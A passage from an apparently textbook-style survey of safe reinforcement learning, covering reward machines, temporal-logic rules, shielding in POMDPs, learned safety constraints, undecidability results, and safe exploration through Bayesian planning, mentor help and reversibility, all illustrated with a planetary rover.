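Some safety rules concern the order of events in a run rather than a total of reward or cost. For example, a rover at a crewed base may enter the airlock only if it has been washed since it last drove through toxic dust. If the state records only the rover's location, a clean rover and a dusty one are in the same state when they reach the airlock door. A reward $R(s,a)$ therefore cannot penalise only the dusty one for entering.

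The state must record more of what has happened during the run, as in the earlier example of a robot that must not enter a room twice. For rules about the order of events, a small finite-state machine that tracks the run's progress can provide this record.

### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) proposed writing the reward function as a finite state machine that the learner can inspect. A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ turns each step into the set of events that occurred, such as "dust" or "wash" (*Counting Reward Automata*, 2023). The machine reads these events rather than reading the environment's state directly. The events move it from one internal state $u$ to another, and the internal state determines which reward function applies.

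The airlock rule needs a machine with two internal states. The table shows the machine's next state and the rover's reward for each event.

| Machine state | Dust | Wash | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Dirty, 0 | Clean, 0 | Clean, +5 |
| Dirty | Dirty, 0 | Clean, 0 | Dirty, −100 |

A rover earns a reward of 5 if it drives through dust, washes and then enters the airlock. It earns −100 if it washes, drives through dust and then enters, although the same three events occur.

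To make this reward Markov, the designer combines the environment and the machine into one model whose states are pairs $(s,u)$. Under action $a$, the model moves from $(s,u)$ to $(s',u')$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$ if the events of that step take the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the transition out of it, so ordinary algorithms apply.

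The larger model is often still small. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses an office grid of 15 by 11 cells in which a robot must visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. A machine for this task needs four internal states, so there are 660 pairs of cell and internal state. A learner with access to the machine can also use each move to update its estimates for all four internal states, by calculating the reward the robot would have received in each.

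In a POMDP, the rover may not detect the dust. The machine's state is then hidden too, and the agent needs a belief over pairs $(s,u)$. For example, if the rover's observations don't reveal which of two roads it took, it may be either at the north gate and dusty or at the south gate and clean. Separate beliefs about location and cleanliness would lose this correlation, just as a controller with a hidden running cost had to track the joint distribution of state and cost.

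Krug and Neider object that somebody has to write a labelling function for each environment and task. Their symbolic reward machines instead use conditions on the raw state, such as whether a coordinate lies within some range. Their learner can also infer the machine, starting from one with a single internal state. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, the learner stores that run and looks for a machine consistent with every stored run. This method requires the environment to provide the correct reward, so it does not help a designer who cannot yet state the rule.

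### Temporal logic

Designers can also write such rules as formulas and let a program build the machine. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point", and $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ means that $q$ happens at some point and $p$ holds until then. A weaker version, $p\,\mathbf{W}\,q$, allows $q$ never to happen, provided that $p$ then holds forever. Three rules for the rover are:

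- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{crater}$: never enter the crater.
- $\neg\text{landslide}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{base}$: reach the base, and do not cross the landslide on the way.
- $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{dust}\rightarrow(\neg\text{airlock}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{wash}))$: after any contact with dust, do not enter the airlock before washing.

A run that breaks the first or third rule does so at a definite step. The machine can have a "violated" state that it enters at that step and never leaves. A reward of −1 on entering this state, with no discounting, makes the expected return the negative of the probability of breaking the rule.

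Other rules can't be confirmed or refuted by any finite part of a run. For example, the formula $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$ requires the rover to keep returning to its charger forever. Rewards for such rules are easy to get wrong. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) recounts that in 2014 Sadigh and colleagues were the first to propose learning from temporal logic without a model, by translating formulas into machines that give out rewards. Five years later, Hahn and colleagues found cases where this translation was wrong and proposed a different one.

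Finite machines also have limited memory. Toro Icarte and Klassen note that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, the patterns that a device with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. They can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but if there is no limit on the length of a run, they cannot check that a rover has washed exactly as often as it got dusty.

### Certain, probable and average safety

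A formula is true or false of a single run, but a policy can produce many different runs, so the designer must decide whether the rule has to hold in all of them, with high probability, or only on average. The seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues differ in this choice and in whether they limit the total cost or the cost at each step. The survey also shows which formulations can be converted into others. In the table, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $d$ and $d_t$ are limits.

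| What the rule limits | Condition | Converts into |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t]\le d$ | Expected cost at each step |
| Expected time in unsafe states | The same, with $c_t=1$ in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere | Expected total cost |
| Probability of ever being unsafe | $\Pr(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe})\le d$ | Only a stricter rule |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le d_t$ for every $t$ | |
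| Total cost of every run | $\Pr(\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\le d)=1$ | Cost at each step, varying limit |
| Cost at each step, fixed limit | $\Pr(c_t\le d)=1$ for every $t$ | Cost at each step, varying limit |
| Cost at each step, varying limit | $\Pr(c_t\le d_t)=1$ for every $t$ | |

Wachi and colleagues convert a limit on the total cost into limits on single steps. They track the remaining budget as the recursively constrained POMDP does, but subtract each step's actual cost instead of its expected cost. If costs are never negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget.

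A designer cannot replace a limit on the total with a limit for each step fixed in advance, because the remaining budget depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose a rover has a budget of 1 unit for two days, and each crossing of rough ground uses 1 unit. To let the rover cross on either day, the limit for each day must be at least 1, but those limits also let it cross on both days. Limits for each step therefore work only if they can depend on the history. When the limit on the total must hold in every run, the designer can make them do so by adding the remaining budget to the state.

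The probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number also caps the probability. But this can be much too strict. If a rover gets stuck in an unsafe area for ten steps in 1% of runs, its probability of being unsafe is 0.01 but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. A limit of 0.05 on the expected number would rule out this behavior, even though the same limit on the probability would allow it. Counting only the first unsafe step in each run, as for the chance constraints described earlier, removes the discrepancy.

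According to Wachi and colleagues, rules that must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than rules about averages. Under partial observability, they also have the advantage that an agent can sometimes guarantee they hold without knowing any probabilities.

### How a shield works when the state is hidden

At each step, a shield removes the actions that could break a stated safety rule, and the learner chooses freely among the rest. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined shields with deep reinforcement learning in POMDPs. Their rules require the agent to avoid one set of states and reach another, both with certainty.

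The designer first supplies a partial model, which lists the transitions that can happen and the observations each state can produce, but not how likely the transitions are. Suppose a rover moves along a ledge with five cells in a row. Cell 5 is a pit. Cell 4 is a slope where the rover may slide into the pit whatever it does. In the other cells, the rover can move left or right, but its wheels may slip and leave it in place. A contact sensor detects the wall at cell 1, and cells 2, 3 and 4 look alike.

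During the run, the shield keeps track of the belief support $B$, the set of states the rover could be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new support is

$$B'=\{\,s' : T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B, \text{ and } Z(s',a,o)>0\,\}.$$

This follows the Bayes update but tracks only which states have nonzero probability. If the rover is in cell 2 and tries to move right, it may slip and stay there, so the support becomes $\{2,3\}$.

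Before the run, the designer computes which supports are winning. A support is winning if some policy can satisfy the rule from there with certainty. Five cells have 31 possible supports. If the only rule is to avoid the pit, the designer first discards the 16 supports that contain cell 5. The next pass discards any support from which every action might lead to a discarded one, which removes the 8 remaining supports that contain the slope. A further pass removes nothing, because the rover can always move left from cells 1 to 3. The 7 supports containing only these cells are winning.

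The shield then allows an action only if every support that could result from it is winning. The rover may move right when the support is $\{2\}$, but when it is $\{2,3\}$, moving right could put the rover on the slope, so the shield blocks that action. The rover then has to go left until it touches the wall, which determines its position. A rover that could observe its position could always move right from cell 2.

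Listing supports one by one is impractical for larger problems, so Carr and colleagues find the winning ones with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. Their shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, where it could no longer be certain of reaching its goal. A shield cannot make the agent go to the goal. If the agent keeps trying all the allowed actions, it will get there with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

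### Why probabilities do not matter for certainty

Fix a policy for the rest of the run, and let $p(s)$ be the probability that it leads to disaster if the true state is $s$. Under belief $b$, the overall probability of disaster is

$$\sum_s b(s)\,p(s).$$

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if $p(s)=0$ for every state $s$ in the support, regardless of the sizes of the positive beliefs. Similarly, it only matters whether each transition probability is positive, because $p(s)$ is zero exactly when no possible path from $s$ leads to disaster.

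A shield is therefore valid for every POMDP with the same possible transitions and observations. If the rule only lists states to avoid, the partial model may include transitions that never occur in reality, but it must not omit any that do. If the real ledge had a loose stone in cell 3 that could throw the rover into the pit, and the designer did not know about it, the shield would allow the rover to wait there. If the rule also requires reaching a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because the shield might otherwise rely on one that does not exist to reach the goal.

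Each unlikely transition that a careful designer adds to the model as a precaution can only shrink the set of supports from which the agent can certainly avoid disaster. With enough additions, the shield blocks every action.

### What shields achieved in experiments

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six small grid worlds where agents had to reach a goal, avoid moving robots, manage fuel or collect rocks. They trained the agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The table shows how many episodes included a violation, averaged over the six environments.

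| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training episodes ended in a violation. The zero violation rates follow from the theory, since the designers had a correct partial model. The last row is more informative because Carr and colleagues applied the shield with a probability that fell over time. The agent occasionally experienced the consequences of actions the shield would otherwise have blocked, and it learned to avoid nearly all of them. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield did not prevent violations.

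Shields also often sped up learning. In one maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, but with a shield it survived and reached the goal after about 47, so it encountered the reward much earlier. The benefit was small in Evade, an environment where the agent flees a faster robot. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of runs without a shield and 8% with one. Many of the actions the shield blocked there were very unlikely to cause a collision. In one situation, the shield blocked two directions and the agent scanned the grid, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

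The main obstacle is the number of possible supports, which is $2^n-1$ for a model with $n$ states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and compute a shield for each. The agent may take only actions that every shield allows. The table compares the two approaches under a time limit of 100,000 seconds.

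| Environment | States in full model | Single shield | Shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 by 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 by 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 by 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 by 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 by 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The 2025 paper claims that the method handles environments about 100 times larger than before, but the reported sizes show a smaller gain. Among models with a known number of states, the largest that the new method handled is about five times the size of the largest that a single shield handled. Agents with a shield split into parts had no violations, but they succeeded in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both succeeded in 95% of runs.

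The designer has to place the boundaries carefully, because each part treats the states just outside it as the end of the run. If the ledge were split between cells 3 and 4, the first shield would allow the agent to move onto the slope, where the second shield would have no safe action to allow. The theorem for rules that only list states to avoid would still hold, because it guarantees that no allowed action leads to the pit, and no action is allowed on the slope. The designer has to check that every support with which the agent can enter a part is winning in that part.

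### When certainty is too much to ask

On the ledge, the shield behaves the same whether the probability that the rover is in cell 3 is one half or one in a million. An imperfect sensor makes this worse, because a reading that is unlikely but possible in some state does not remove that state from the support. A shield against rocky ground would therefore never let the cave rover into tunnel A, and neither would a damage limit on every run.

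*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reports this problem for an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a runway's centre line. The network's errors left so many states possible that no support was winning, so a shield based on supports was useless.

Their alternative assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and has labelled examples of what the network reports in each state. They use the examples to calculate a confidence interval for each observation probability. Each set of probabilities within the intervals gives a belief, so the shield tracks a range of beliefs. It starts from an ordinary shield, built for an agent that sees the state. It allows an action only if, under every belief in the range, the ordinary shield would allow that action with probability at least $\beta$.

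On the ledge, an ordinary shield would let the rover move right from cell 2 but not from cell 3. Suppose the rover has a better sensor, and the data imply that it is in cell 2 with probability between 0.92 and 0.97. It is allowed to move right with $\beta=0.9$ but not with $\beta=0.95$.

In four test environments, this shield and its variants were safer than the best earlier methods. The shield's guarantee is weaker than that of a shield based on supports, because it holds only with high probability over the labelled data and covers each action rather than the whole run. Small risks can therefore add up, as they did for the insulin controller. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version samples beliefs instead of bounding them, but has no such guarantee.

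### Learning a rule from labelled runs

All these methods need someone to state the rule, but people can often recognise a bad run without being able to state the rule it breaks. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles. Its passengers may not mind an occasional splash, but they object if the car keeps soaking pedestrians. The car's model was built for navigation and does not count puddles.

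In their method, a person labels complete runs as having no, mild or severe side effects. An algorithm then fits a small probabilistic machine that reads the events of a run and, at the end, predicts its label. The planner combines this machine with the environment, as with a reward machine, and solves a CMDP that limits both the side effects and the loss of performance on the main task.

They tested this in a driving task and in a task where a robot pushes a box across a rug. In the box task, a side effect was mild if the robot had dirtied at most 25% of the rug by the end and severe if it had dirtied more. With 75 labelled runs, a machine with four internal states predicted 67% of labels correctly, and one with eight predicted 91%. The original policy caused severe side effects in 95% of runs. When the planner was allowed to give up 20% of its performance, it avoided all side effects in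 10,000 simulated runs. When it was allowed to give up only 15%, it found no solution.

An earlier method based on lexicographic slack failed on these tasks, partly because it gives each state only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the total slack, as in the slack rule described earlier. With a total slack of 5 and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 0.05 per state. In a small test, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which required a slack of 5. The new method allowed this because it could use all the slack on a single action, while the earlier method could never allow it.

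Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, replace the small machine with a recurrent neural network, which summarises the history in a list of numbers. At each step, the network gives a probability that the run is still safe, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole run. A hundred steps at 0.999 give a score of about 0.90, while a single step at 0.01 brings the score below 0.01. The score attributes a bad run to particular steps, so standard learning algorithms can use it.

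The simulated robots had to obey rules such as spending at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The learner was not told the rules, but in the main experiments at least about 90% of its runs obeyed them, which was the target. A policy without the network's summary of the history did worse on several tasks, as expected if the current state omits information the rule depends on.

Learned rules also have drawbacks. Low and Kumar used about 400,000 runs for each task, recorded while an agent with no safety constraint was learning. Collecting such data requires unsafe behaviour, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital. A script that knew the true rule supplied the labels, so the experiments do not show how the method copes with inconsistent human judgements. Srivastava and colleagues need less data, but they assume the designer already knows which events matter,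 such as puddles and pedestrians. If pedestrians are not recorded, the machine cannot learn that splashing them is worse, however many labels it gets.

### What no algorithm can decide or learn

For some types of rule, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that satisfies the temporal logic formula expressing the rule. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The table draws on *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) and *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). It assumes a known model and runs of unlimited length.

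| Can some policy... | Answer |
|---|---|
| avoid the crater forever, with probability 1? | Decidable in exponential time |
| reach the base, with probability 1? | Decidable in exponential time |
| keep returning to the charger forever, with probability 1? | Decidable in exponential time |
| stop visiting the crater from some point on, with probability 1? | Undecidable |
| reach the base, with probability at least 0.95? | Undecidable |

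A requirement that the agent be certain to reach the base is easier to check than a requirement that it have a 95% chance, because certainty depends only on which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of possible states.

Supports are not enough to answer the fourth question. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states in which the agent never receives any information. The agent is certain to reach the second state, and it cannot satisfy a rule that it must eventually stop visiting that state. The support soon contains both states and never changes again. An algorithm that uses only supports has to classify this one as good or bad. If it classifies a support by its best state, it wrongly concludes that the agent satisfies the rule, and classifying by the worst state gives wrong answers in other examples.

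These results are less damaging in practice. The proofs for probability-1 questions rely on policies with unlimited memory, and the 2013 paper shows that such questions become decidable if the controller's memory is finite, as it is in any real machine. Belly and colleagues show that supports are also enough for a broad class of rules if the agent regularly learns its exact state, for example because the system occasionally resets and the agent can observe the reset. If a run has a fixed number of steps, a planner can in principle check every history.

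Finite memory does not make every rule learnable. A formula is PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct) if, in any environment, a reasonable amount of data is enough to find, with high probability, a policy that is close to the best. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable only if its truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps, which rules out "never enter the crater".

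A finite amount of data cannot distinguish a tiny risk from none. Suppose a learner watches a rover use one of two routes for a million steps and sees no accident. If the route has a one in a hundred million chance of an accident at each step, the learner had a 99% chance of seeing none. Yet a rover that uses this route forever will have an accident with probability 1, while the other route may be safe. However much data the learner has, a risk could be small enough to go unnoticed and still cause an accident in an endless run. Over 1,000 steps, however, the same risk adds up to only one in 100,000, so the error is tolerable if the rule covers only a fixed number of steps.

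Discounting avoids the problem in a similar way, by giving the distant future almost no weight. But a discounted penalty for entering the crater is a different rule from never entering it. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* makes a related criticism of existing methods that turn temporal logic into rewards. Their best policies match the original formula only in the limit of certain settings, which no actual run of the algorithm can reach. A shield can enforce "never" because its list of possible transitions comes from its designer, not from data.

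## Avoiding harm while the environment is still unknown

A shield can protect a learner from the first step onward because the designer has already listed every possible transition. Most learners start with less information and have to find out what their actions do. The usual POMDP objective includes no separate requirement for this learning period, because it scores one policy in a given model.

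Safe learning also judges every policy that the agent uses on the way. In their 2025 paper on shields, Carr and colleagues state this as a formal requirement. If the agent uses the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ in the POMDP $\mathcal{M}$ during training, and $\varphi$ is the safety rule, then

$$\mathcal{M}(\pi_i)\models\varphi \qquad \text{for all } i=1,\dots,n.$$

Every policy the agent uses while learning, including the poor early ones, must satisfy the safety constraint in the real environment. A bound on the average violation is not enough, because cautious policies can offset dangerous ones. Simão (2023) points out in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most learning algorithms for constrained problems guarantee safety only after the learning phase, so operators cannot deploy them directly.

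This requirement covers the whole of training only if the rule must hold with certainty. If the rule tolerates some failures, small risks add up over many policies, as they did over the insulin controller's many decisions, so the designer needs a limit on the total risk during training.

### Learning as planning with an unknown model

Defenders of the POMDP can reply, as in the first section, that $J(\pi)$ already counts every loss during learning if the hidden state includes the unknown facts about the environment.

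*Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes the standard construction, the Bayes-adaptive POMDP. The agent estimates each probability from counts of what has happened. For example, a rover's designer might express a prior opinion about a slope as starting counts of three successful climbs and one slip. The rover then estimates the chance of a successful climb as 3/4, and as 4/5 after one more success. If the rover can observe its state, the state and the counts together form the state of a larger MDP. Otherwise, it cannot tell which slope it has just climbed or which count to raise, so the counts become part of the hidden state, and the belief is a distribution over pairs of states and counts.

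The result is an ordinary POMDP, and its optimal policy needs no extra rule for exploration. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such a policy chooses actions both for their immediate reward and for information that will bring more reward later. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns.

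For example, a rover can collect one sample a day on a known route. A new route would give two a day if the ground is firm, but if the ground is soft, the rover sinks on the first day and collects nothing more. The rover's belief assigns probability 0.2 to soft ground, and it can spend a day on a test that shows whether the ground is soft. The table shows the expected number of samples.

| Plan | 5 days left | 10 days left |
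|---|---|---|
| Stay on the known route | 5 | 10 |
| Take the new route at once | 8 | 16 |
| Test the soil first | 7.2 | 16.2 |

With ten days left, testing the soil is worth the lost day. With five days left it is not, and the best policy accepts a 20% chance of sinking. If the operators add a penalty of more than four samples for losing the rover, the best policy tests the soil in both cases. As its defenders say, the model measures the value of exploration in terms of reward, but it treats the loss of the rover the same way. An optimal policy can therefore break a rule that the rover must never sink.

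### Is safe exploration just learning with low regret?

A related argument uses regret, the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy and that of the learner. Suppose the learner goes through a series of POMDP episodes. If disasters reduce reward so much that they account for most of the total regret, a learner with low regret has to avoid them while still gathering information that helps in later episodes. On this view, safe exploration needs no separate objective, because researchers need only design learners with low regret, and some reward functions will force those learners to be safe.

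Theorists usually count regret as low if its average per step approaches zero, but an agent can meet this standard and still cause many disasters. Suppose total regret is bounded by the square root of the number of episodes, and each wreck adds 1 to regret. After a million episodes, the bound allows 1,000 wrecks, although average regret is only 0.001 per episode. Raising the penalty for a wreck does not necessarily lower the number allowed, because standard bounds grow in proportion to the range of possible rewards. The bound rises with the penalty, so it allows about as many wrecks as before.

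Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore set a stricter goal in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, then multiply the scores to get the probability of avoiding it throughout. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 steps falls short by only 0.001 per step on average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about one in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total shortfall, compared with a human mentor, to approach zero.

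### One choice between two buttons

Traps cause a deeper problem, because no learner can guarantee low regret when traps are possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two buttons. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

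In this example, the high reward is 1 per step and the low reward is 0. The left button is good in one possible world, and the right button is good in the other. A learner that presses left with probability $p$ loses a share $1-p$ of the attainable reward in the first world and a share $p$ in the second. These shares add up to 1, so the learner loses at least half in at least one world. Better algorithms and more memory don't help, because the learner must choose before it sees any evidence.

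A Bayes-adaptive POMDP can represent this problem exactly. With equal prior probabilities, every policy has an expected reward of one half per step. Every policy is therefore optimal, so choosing an optimal policy does not protect against harm.

If a third button safely pays 0.4 per step forever, maximising expected reward still means gambling on one of the other two, which pay 0.5 on average. Minimising worst-case regret also means gambling, because the safe button has a regret of 0.6 per step in both worlds, while a coin toss between the other two has a regret of only 0.5. If the bad outcome paid −1 instead of 0, the safe button would be the better choice under both methods. Minimising regret therefore leads to safety only if the designer already knows that disaster is possible and has given it a low enough reward.

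Most regret theorems avoid the problem by assumption, and Plaut and colleagues list several ways they do this. Some theorems return the agent to the start at regular intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach is to compare the agent's performance only with the best it could still achieve after its earlier mistakes. An agent that has pressed the wrong button then counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

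### Wrong priors and intractable plans

A Bayesian agent can do better than chance only if its prior contains real information. Plaut and colleagues (2024) state that the prior must include the true environment, or something close to it, and that the agent must be able to compute or approximate its updated beliefs.

A prior that gives the truth a positive probability can still mislead the agent. If the rover with ten days left believed that the ground was soft with probability 0.01, taking the new route at once would be worth 19.8 samples and testing first only 17.9. It would therefore skip the test, and if the ground were soft, it would find out only by sinking. If it believed that the probability was 0.9, staying on the known route would be worth 10 samples and testing 9.9, so it would never test and never learn that the ground was firm. More data would correct either belief, but an agent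 following its own plan would not collect the data in time.

Computation is also an obstacle. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of combinations of state and accumulated information grows exponentially with the planning horizon, even when the agent observes the state. Most planners therefore rely on heuristics or approximations. An approximate planner may miss a rare danger that the exact plan would avoid, so the guarantee of optimality does not apply to the system operators run.

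### Asking someone who knows

A learner can solve the two-button problem if it can ask a person which button to press. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the agent occasionally have an adviser choose its action, and proves a regret bound without assuming that the environment can be reset or is free of traps. The designer has to tune the algorithm in advance to how far ahead rewards matter. An agent with a fixed probability $p$ of entering a trap can expect to lose about a fraction $p$ of all later reward, so $p$ must be smaller when rewards matter further into the future.

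Kosoy's method assumes finitely many states and possible environments. The 2024 method of Plaut and colleagues drops this assumption and replaces it with what they call local generalisation. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then for some constant $L$

$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

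For example, if $L$ is 0.01 per metre and the mentor has shown the rover what to do at a point three metres away, repeating that action at its current position adds at most 0.03 to the risk. The agent acts on what it has learned unless the situation is unfamiliar, in which case it asks the mentor.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor about only a shrinking share of situations is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. It can succeed if the mentor's policy also comes from a class simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Both the agent's regret and its rate of asking then approach zero.

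Their 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in an MDP with traps and infinitely many states. However, the agent may learn slowly. When $n$ numbers describe each state, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step falls over a million steps by a factor of about 32 when $n$ is 1, but by less than 2 when $n$ is 10.

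The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the state. In a POMDP, a dangerous situation may look exactly like a familiar safe one, so the agent would have no reason to ask for help.

### Staying able to return

If nobody is available to ask, the agent can at least avoid actions it cannot undo. The modal task described earlier, "you should always be able to return to the start", is meant to ensure this.

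To express such instructions, Skalse and Abate define a modal reward $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$, which depends on the environment's transition function $\tau$ as well as on the state and action. For example, an agent might get 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot get back to the start. Their Theorem 3 has two parts:

- For every modal reward and every known $\tau$, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way.
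- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward does so for every $\tau$.

To prove the first part, we fix $\tau$ and set $R(s,a)=R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$. The second part is nearly true by definition, since "vacuous" means that one ordinary reward fits every environment. The important question is whether realistic instructions are vacuous, and a small example shows that this one is not.

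Suppose a rover can either wait at its base or drive into a valley with interesting rocks and wait there. In one possible environment a ramp leads out of the valley, and in another the ramp has collapsed. A rover that waits in the valley never tries the ramp, so its run is the same in both environments, and any ordinary reward gives this policy the same return in both. The same is true of waiting at the base. The operators prefer the valley if the ramp is intact and the base if it has collapsed, but no ordinary reward can rank the two policies differently in the two environments.

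Skalse and Abate argue that a reward for one known environment is not enough, because reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments. They also give a practical reason to care about what is possible. If a simulator underestimates some dangers, an agent trained in it to avoid states that could quickly lead to disaster should be safer in the real world than one trained only to avoid the disaster itself.

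Putting the unknown map into the hidden state gets around the theorem, as before, but the rover may be unable to identify a way back even when one exists. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), describes two equally likely environments in which the way back from a place B runs through different points. Because a return route exists in both environments, a penalty for entering places without one would not apply to B, even though a rover there would not know which route to take.

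### A constraint on exploration

Moldovan and Abbeel turn the instruction into a constraint that takes account of what the agent knows. The agent explores with a policy $\pi_o$ until its operators recall it at a random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. If $\beta$ is the agent's belief about the transition function $P$, exploration is safe at level $\delta$ when some single return policy satisfies

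$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}(\text{the agent reaches } s_0)\Big]\ge\delta.$$

Going to B counts as safe only if the same $\pi_r$ works across the possible environments, so it is not enough for each environment to have some way back. Within this constraint, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for visiting places it knows little about.

The constraint applies to whole policies because forbidding particular states or actions would not be enough. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the same action belongs to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. A rover might cross a weak bridge once with little danger, for instance, but be sure to fall if it keeps crossing.

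The agent also cannot average the possible environments into one model. Suppose a rover's way home leads through a gate that is unlocked with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently jammed. In the averaged model, each push opens the gate with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps pushing is certain to get home. In reality, it has a 20% chance of never getting home.

Deciding whether any safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore uses the averaged model with a correction that makes the constraint stricter. For an action that either always works, with probability $q$, or never does, the correction is a penalty of $2q(1-q)$ for each attempt. At the gate this is 0.32. If $v$ is the corrected value of pushing until the gate opens, then

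$$v=0.8-0.32+0.2v,$$

which gives $v=0.6$. The true probability of getting home is 0.8, so the correction doubles the estimated chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. Their grid experiments contain the same case. A move was safe with probability 0.8, but the algorithm made it only when the required level was 0.6 or lower.

After every step, the algorithm solves an MDP to find the best return policy, then a constrained MDP to find the best exploration policy. The constrained MDP's solution usually picks randomly among several actions. This sometimes made the explorer wander aimlessly, so the algorithm takes the safest of those actions instead.

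In the grid experiments, each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time. It could see the heights of neighbouring squares. An ordinary explorer got stuck in places it could not climb out of, while the safe explorer kept moving and so mapped more of the grid.

Moldovan and Abbeel then used real terrain data to simulate a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The table shows how much each explorer reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy, and how long it took to plan each step.

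| Explorer | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it gained less information than any of the constrained rovers. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the averaged model did as badly as the unconstrained rover, so the correction was essential. With the constraint set to 1.0, safe exploration was impossible.

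The safety level does not limit the risk of the whole expedition, because the algorithm treats the rover's current position as the new home after each step, so a small risk can recur thousands of times. The method also depends heavily on the rover having a satellite map, knowing its own position and which slopes it can climb, and being able to measure terrain from a distance. It would not protect the rover from a danger that the rover could discover only by driving into it.

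### Measures of side effects

Researchers use the same idea to prevent harm that the reward function does not account for. Skalse and Abate classify this work on side effects under modal tasks, and see it as a way to make agents more robust to errors in the reward.

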